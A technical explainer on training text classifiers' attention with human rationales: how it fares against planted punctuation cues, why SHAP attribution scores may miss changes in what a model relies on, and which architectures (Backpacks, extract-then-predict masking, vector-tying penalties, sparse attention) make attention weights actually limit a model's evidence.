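Rationales did best again, but the differences are uncertain. Each group had only three runs, and the standard deviation was 0.24 for rationales and up to 0.34 for random words. For BERT, the paper reports a standard deviation of zero for every score on reversed cues with rationales. Three training runs are unlikely to agree that closely, so it's hard to know how much BERT's scores varied. With mean squared error, DeBERTa's published scores are identical for rationales and random words.

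The effect of $\lambda$, the weight of the attention loss, is further evidence that the content of the rationales matters. When the cue appeared in half of the training reviews and the researchers used rationales, a larger $\lambda$ clearly improved the scores on reversed cues. In their main experiments, they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best classification performance on a development set, which is not necessarily the value that best protects against a spurious cue.

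### Why the SHAP scores stayed the same

Herrewijnen and colleagues also measured how well the models' SHAP scores agreed with the human rationales, using 100 test texts from each dataset except VAST. On the full SST dataset, supervision with rationales raised the AUC for BERT's attention from 0.49 to an average of 0.79 over the five losses. The AUC for SHAP fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

SHAP agreed better with the rationales when models classified better, whatever had caused the improvement. For BERT trained on 500 IMDb reviews, the AUC for SHAP rose from 0.53 to 0.59 with rationales and to 0.58 with random words.

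When 75% of the training reviews contained the planted cue, rationales raised BERT's F1 on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, but the AUC for SHAP only rose from 0.54 to 0.55. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave open whether SHAP failed to detect a change in the words the model relied on or the model's behaviour changed for some other reason.

The way they scored SHAP could hide a large change. An average review has 456 unmarked tokens, and AUC compares each marked token with all of them. Suppose 20 of them are cue punctuation, and training moves them from above every marked token to below every one. The AUC then rises by only

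$$\frac{20}{456} \approx 0.04$$

The measure would barely change even if the model stopped relying on the cue entirely, and supervised BERT still relied on the cue heavily. The SHAP scores of the punctuation marks themselves would be a better test.

SHAP can also miss a change for a deeper reason. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods that satisfy two conditions. One is completeness, which requires the scores for an input $x$ to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs $X$:

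$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The other is linearity, which requires that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, such scores can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to a change in one feature.

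For example, suppose a model's score is +1 when a review ends with an exclamation mark and −1 when it ends with a question mark. If the model treats masked punctuation like an exclamation mark, masking the exclamation mark changes nothing, and SHAP gives it a score of zero, even though changing it to a question mark would flip the prediction. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP failed here, but it makes stable SHAP scores weak evidence of stable reliance.

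The second possibility is that supervision changed the predictions without changing how much each word affected them. Suppose the unsupervised model gives unmodified positive reviews a score of −0.2 and negative ones −0.8, and predicts "positive" for any score above zero, so it labels every review negative. Adding 0.5 to every score makes all the labels correct, but SHAP scores for the model's output stay the same because the constant cancels in the difference above. Such a shift could explain part of the improvement on unmodified reviews. It could also explain some of the rise on reversed cues if the model began to label more of those reviews positive regardless of their punctuation.

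Researchers could avoid both problems with a direct test: swap the exclamation marks in a review for question marks and measure how far the model's score moves. Any constant shift in the scores cancels out, so the difference measures the model's reliance on the cue. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The reversed reviews come close to this test, but F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls on.

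### Whether more informative rationales help more

If the gains come from the content of the marked words, rationales that contain more of the evidence should produce larger gains. Kamp and colleagues tested this on six datasets, divided into 14 versions. The tasks were argument detection, sentiment analysis, hate speech detection, natural language inference, and two that involve detecting whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name. They trained BERT, ModernBERT and two small decoders, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with three random seeds each, and supervised attention in the last layer.

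Supervision raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero in only 10 of those, five of them for BERT. BERT's largest gain was in recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to 0.79. On familiar topics, it rose by 1%. ModernBERT's F1 on HateXplain rose by 22% to about 0.61, which was still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without supervision.

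Kamp and colleagues measured how informative the rationales were by their sufficiency score, which is near zero when the marked words alone give the model the same confidence as the full text. They expected larger performance gains on datasets with lower scores. For BERT, the rank correlation across the six datasets was −0.49, in the expected direction but far from significant (p = 0.33). With only six datasets, the correlation would have to be about −0.89 to reach the usual significance threshold. The other models showed weak correlations or none.

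The tasks with names and phrases are informative because the marked words determine the label. For example, when the task is to detect whether a sentence mentions a person, the rationale is the person's name. Supervision changed BERT's F1 by between −1% and +3% on the eight versions of these tasks, but F1 was already between 0.84 and 0.97 without it, so there was little room for improvement.

When the researchers compared individual texts, the models usually classified those with the highest sufficiency scores more accurately than those with the lowest, so texts in which the unmarked words mattered more seemed easier. On BERT's best task, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher for the top tenth of texts than for the bottom tenth. But much of this difference follows from how the score is calculated. With two labels, a text can score above 0.5 only if the model is more than 50% confident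 in the correct label on the full text, which means that it classified the text correctly.

Kamp and colleagues found that supervision did not bring the sufficiency scores closer to zero. If the models had learned to decide from the marked words, those words alone should have preserved more of their confidence. Eilertsen and colleagues did find better sufficiency after supervision, but they did not test the same words before and after, as Kamp and colleagues did. The result from Kamp and colleagues supports the explanation that attention supervision made the head better at selecting words without making the model rely on them more.

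## Designs in which attention weights do limit what a model can use

The arguments against attention supervision depend on the model's architecture. In BERT, tokens exchange information before the supervised layer, and evidence can also reach [CLS] without passing through the supervised weights. In designs that prevent both, a small weight on a word limits how much the word's content can affect the prediction. Supervising such weights would change what the model relies on.

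### When a weight limits a word's influence

The simplest such model gives each word a fixed vector $e_j$ and applies attention directly to these vectors. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) uses one as an illustration, and the simpler model that Wiegreffe and Pinter used to test attention weights is similar. If the classifier's readout weights are $w$, the score is

$$s = w \cdot \sum_j a_j e_j = \sum_j a_j p_j, \qquad p_j = w \cdot e_j$$

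Here $p_j$ is the score the text would get if word $j$ had all the attention. Suppose every $p_j$ lies between −1 and 1, and the unmarked words have a total weight of 0.05. If the weights stay the same, replacing all the unmarked words can change the score by at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

This limit holds under three conditions:

- Each vector depends only on its own word. Otherwise, replacing a cue could also change the vectors at the marked words.
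- The weighted average is the only route to the output. A residual connection or an unsupervised head could carry the cue around it.
- The per-word scores are bounded. Otherwise, a cue's large score could offset its small weight.

Different weights can still produce the same output. If "hate" and a question mark both score −1, moving all the weight from the question mark to "hate" leaves the total at −1. But replacing "hate" now changes the prediction, while replacing the question mark does not, so the model relies on a different token even though its output is the same. None of the three arguments against attention supervision applies to this design as long as the weights don't depend on the cue.

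However, a model this simple can't handle negation. Suppose its weights match the human rationales exactly, and annotators mark both words in "not good" and "not bad", so each word has a weight of 0.5. To classify both phrases correctly, the model must give "good" a lower score than "bad", but to classify "good" and "bad" correctly on their own, it must give "good" the higher score.

Backpack language models give each word several vectors that stay the same in every context. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) used 16 per word and predicted the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. A transformer that reads the text computes the weights. The largest Backpack model had about the same perplexity (20.1 against 20.2) as a standard transformer, where perplexity measures prediction error, but it needed 170 million parameters instead of 124 million.

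A Backpack performs somewhat worse than a transformer of equal size. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 24.6 for a Backpack and 21.1 for a transformer, each with about 70 million parameters. Allowing negative weights reduced the Backpack's perplexity to 23.5, close to the 23.4 of a smaller transformer with as many layers as the one inside the Backpack. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from using parameters for word vectors instead of layers.

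Skianis and colleagues also avoid normalising the weighted sum, because each word's contribution would then depend on the others. They instead normalise the word vectors beforehand, which helps keep the vectors' lengths similar. Neither study supervised the weights with human rationales, so the results show how the design affects performance but not how well supervision would work in it.

### Influence through the choice of weights

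Even in these models, a cue can affect the prediction by changing how the other words share the weight. Suppose a review calls the plot good and the acting bad, and ends with an exclamation mark or a question mark. "Good" scores +1, "bad" scores −1 and everything else scores 0. An annotator marks both "good" and "bad". The network that computes the weights reads the whole review, so it can give all the weight to "good" when it finds an exclamation mark and to "bad" when it finds a question mark:

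$$1 \times (+1) + 0 \times (-1) = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 \times (+1) + 1 \times (-1) = -1$$

The punctuation's attention weight and score are both zero, but changing the punctuation flips the prediction. A loss that penalises only the weight on unmarked words is zero in both cases.

A target of 0.5 for each marked word makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give a score of 0.1 or −0.1, which is enough to predict the right label, and the squared error on each word is only 0.0025.

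The problem is worse if annotators mark only the words that support the label. They would then mark "good" in the positive review and "bad" in the negative one, although both reviews contain both words. A head can match these rationales only if it has information about the label, which the cue provides, so the attention loss rewards the model for using the cue.

A derivative separates the two kinds of influence. If $x_c$ is the cue's vector, then

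$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_c} = a_c \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_c} + \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_c}$$

The term with $a_c$ is the effect of the cue's own content, which shrinks as the cue's weight does. The sum is the cue's effect on the weights. Because the weights always add up to one, this sum is zero if the cue only moves weight between words with equal scores. The gap therefore matters most for texts with conflicting evidence.

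Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, demonstrated this kind of influence on IMDB reviews. They used fixed word vectors and allowed attention only to the first five words of a review and to four meaningless tokens (A, B, C and D) added to every review. A network that read the whole review computed the weights. When the model summed the weighted vectors, token A received 68% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones. B, C and D together received 93% in negative reviews. The four tokens were the same in every review, so only their weights could carry information about the label.

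Attention supervision would penalise this solution, because no annotator would mark the four tokens. Bai and colleagues propose training the classifier with random attention weights, then freezing it and training only the attention. This stops the classifier from learning a code based on meaningless tokens. The method wouldn't help with "good" and "bad", because their scores of +1 and −1 are reasonable under any weights.

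*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) studied models in which one network selects parts of the input and another predicts from the selection. In one such model, the second network classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, because the first had already identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the best selector leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. In their example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can pick the appropriate image and omit the blood test, although the test affects every prediction. Human rationales would make it harder to encode a label in an arbitrary pixel or word, but a cue could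 still determine which features the selector picks without being picked itself.

One way to close the gap is to compute each word's pre-softmax attention score from that word alone. A cue could then only scale the other words' weights by a common factor, which can't favour "good" over "bad". But the ratio of the weight on "good" to the weight on "bad" would be the same in every review, so the model could no longer use context to determine which word matters. Backpacks perform well because their weights depend on context, but this also lets a cue influence the prediction through those weights.

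### Masking words before encoding

Extract-then-predict models, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, remove unselected words before the classifier encodes the text. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, used one BERT model as the extractor and another as the predictor. The extractor gives each token a mask value $\hat{\alpha}_i$ close to 0 or 1, and the predictor receives

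$$\hat{\alpha}_i\, e_i + (1 - \hat{\alpha}_i)\, e_{\text{mask}}$$

where $e_{\text{mask}}$ is the vector that BERT uses for hidden words. In the supervised version, the loss combines the label loss with the average error in predicting the human rationale $\alpha$ over the $L$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\lambda}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{CE}(\alpha_i, \hat{\alpha}_i)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy. Carton and colleagues tested the models on reading comprehension (MultiRC), fact-checking (FEVER) and natural language inference (e-SNLI, which adds human rationales to SNLI).

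| Accuracy (%) | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Masking without rationale supervision | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Masking with rationale supervision | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best model | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

The supervised masking model beat ordinary BERT only on FEVER. On MultiRC, the extractor's mistakes probably explain much of the shortfall. BERT's accuracy rose to 74% when it received only the words that people had marked. But Carton and colleagues found that it needed about 60% of those words to do better than with the full text, and the supervised extractor identified 53%.

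Carton and colleagues' best model on each dataset adds a vector to each token that labels it as important or unimportant, but leaves every word visible to the predictor. They acknowledge that this gives only a weak guarantee that the predictor uses the important words. Across all their variants, leaving the words visible was associated with about 1 point higher accuracy on MultiRC, 0.6 points higher on FEVER and 1 point lower on e-SNLI. Other changes, such as penalising missed rationale words more heavily, also contributed to the best results.

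Masking prevents information mixing because the predictor never receives the masked words, so they can't affect its output by any other route through the predictor either. The predictor's attention weights may still not be unique, but the mask limits its evidence whatever those weights are. The mask must be exactly zero, since a small value leaves a trace of the word that later layers could amplify. Carton and colleagues never mask the question in MultiRC or the claim in FEVER, so the predictor can still learn to guess from those alone.

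The extractor reads the full text, so a cue can still influence which words it selects. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that selected only a full stop from a positive beer review. If an extractor selects full stops mainly from positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat them as evidence of a positive label, even when full stops are equally common in negative reviews.

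In one of their experiments, a predictor reached about 95% training accuracy on text selected by an extractor that had no incentive to choose informative words. A model trained on full reviews classified the same selections with only 58% accuracy, so the selected words contained little evidence about sentiment. The predictor may have memorised its training texts, since it did much worse on new ones.

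Liu and colleagues' other test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select words from each review that would make the predictor choose the wrong label. The attacker usually succeeded against an ordinary extract-then-predict model. They then trained the predictor to give each label equal probability on the attacker's selections, which reduced the attacker's success to about 50%. This training also improved agreement with human rationales in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by up to 9 points, without reducing accuracy. The method discourages the use of meaningless words, but a cue can still determine which of two meaningful words the extractor selects.

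*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes the same weakness as a "dominant selector", which determines the label itself and encodes it in the selection. The paper also reports that masking reduced performance. On film reviews, a basic extract-then-predict model had an F1 score of 0.930, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier.

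Their own model reached 0.975 by classifying the unmasked text. The same network also produces a mask for each class, and training adjusts each mask so that the network can predict the class from the words it keeps. This avoids the dominant selector, because the classifier never learns from the masked text. But the masks explain the model's predictions without restricting what it uses, so evidence can still mix between words and reach the output by any route.

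### Keeping vectors close to their words

A less drastic option is to let words exchange information but penalise large changes to their vectors. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried this in a recurrent network with one attention layer. If $h_t$ is the network's vector at word $t$ and $e_t$ is the word's input vector, the penalty for a text of $T$ words is

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

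where $\delta$ sets its strength. They also tried attaching each input vector to the network's vector at that word, and training the network to predict hidden words as BERT does. To test how much the predictions depended on attention, they shuffled the trained weights within each text. The table shows F1 before shuffling and the number of points lost.

| Method | SST, F1 | SST, points lost | IMDB, F1 | IMDB, points lost |
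|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 5.0 | 88.3 | 13.4 |
| Input vectors attached | 83.7 | 4.7 | 88.3 | 14.0 |
| Distance penalty | 83.5 | 18.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Predicting hidden words | 82.8 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 26.5 |

Shuffling hurt performance more than three times as much with the distance penalty as without it, while the penalty lowered F1 before shuffling by only about a point. Attaching the input vectors made little difference, probably because the classifier could still use the context in the network's vectors.

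Tutek and Šnajder also applied the classifier to each word's vector separately to get the probability corresponding to $p_j$. In one SST sentence, the ordinary network gave almost every word, including neutral ones, about the same probability as the whole sentence. The distance penalty moved the neutral words' probabilities closer to 0.5. When most words have about the same probability, moving attention between them hardly changes the prediction.

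The penalty therefore weakens the argument about mixing and leaves fewer alternative weights that produce the same prediction. It doesn't eliminate mixing, because a trace of a cue that is a tenth as large adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty, and a readout weight ten times larger restores its effect. This network had no route around its attention layer, but BERT's residual connections and other heads would still provide one.

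Tutek and Šnajder did not supervise attention with human rationales, and they warn that their method isn't enough to make attention a faithful explanation. In a preliminary test, the method's effect often weakened in deeper networks. On IMDB, shuffling lowered performance by 43 points with one layer and 21 with three. They continued this work in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (2022).

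### Blocking exchange between words

Researchers can also stop tokens from exchanging information. *Learning to Deceive* describes a version of BERT in which two groups of tokens can't attend to each other in any layer. [CLS] attends to both groups, but no other token attends to it, so [CLS] can't pass information between the groups.

If one group contains the marked words and the other contains the rest, no cue from outside the rationale can enter the marked words' vectors, so the argument about mixing does not apply to them. [CLS] can still collect the cue directly in any layer, so the attention loss would have to cover all its heads and layers. Even then, long value vectors could offset small weights, and the cue could influence how [CLS] divides its attention between the marked words. New texts have no human rationale, so another network would have to predict the groups before the model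 encodes the text, and the cue could affect that prediction too.

Blocking all exchange between tokens avoids the need for groups, but RoBERTa-base performed clearly worse when Hassid and colleagues did this. Ferreira and colleagues tried a softer version, constrained training on rollout, which weakens paths from unmarked words in every layer without removing them in advance.

### Sparse attention

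Softmax gives every token some weight. Sparsemax, an alternative, can set weights to exactly zero, so even a very long vector at an excluded position contributes nothing to the head's output. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found that this limits the model to a few internal vectors, but not to a few words.

They trained recurrent networks and small transformers on three classification datasets. They measured the importance of each internal vector and each input word by calculating how strongly the prediction responded to small changes in it. The table gives the average rank correlation between attention and importance on IMDB.

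| Model | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax | Input words, softmax | Input words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

On IMDB, sparse attention identified the important internal vectors almost perfectly in the recurrent network, but its agreement with the important words fell in both models. Each internal vector was also still influenced by many words. On a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence), the recurrent network scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. The results were less uniform on SST, where the recurrent network's correlation with input words rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Meister and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, but the IMDB results are what we would expect if words exchange information before the attention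 layer.

Sparse attention therefore prevents vector length from offsetting a zero weight, but information can still mix across tokens in earlier layers or bypass the attention layer. Sparsity also weakens the argument about alternative weights, because the null-space theorem requires every weight to be positive and doesn't guarantee alternatives when some are zero.

More recent work makes attention sparse throughout the network, which could also reduce mixing. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traced how a language model connected the word "large" to the prediction "small". In the sparse model, five attention components in the late layers accounted for 80% of the connection, while the ordinary model had a much more complicated circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this approach requires further training of an existing language model.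 That training encourages sparse connections rather than agreement with human rationales, so an attention loss would still be needed to favour the marked words. With fewer connections between words, a cue would have fewer ways to reach the marked words' vectors, but the cue could still influence which connections the model uses.
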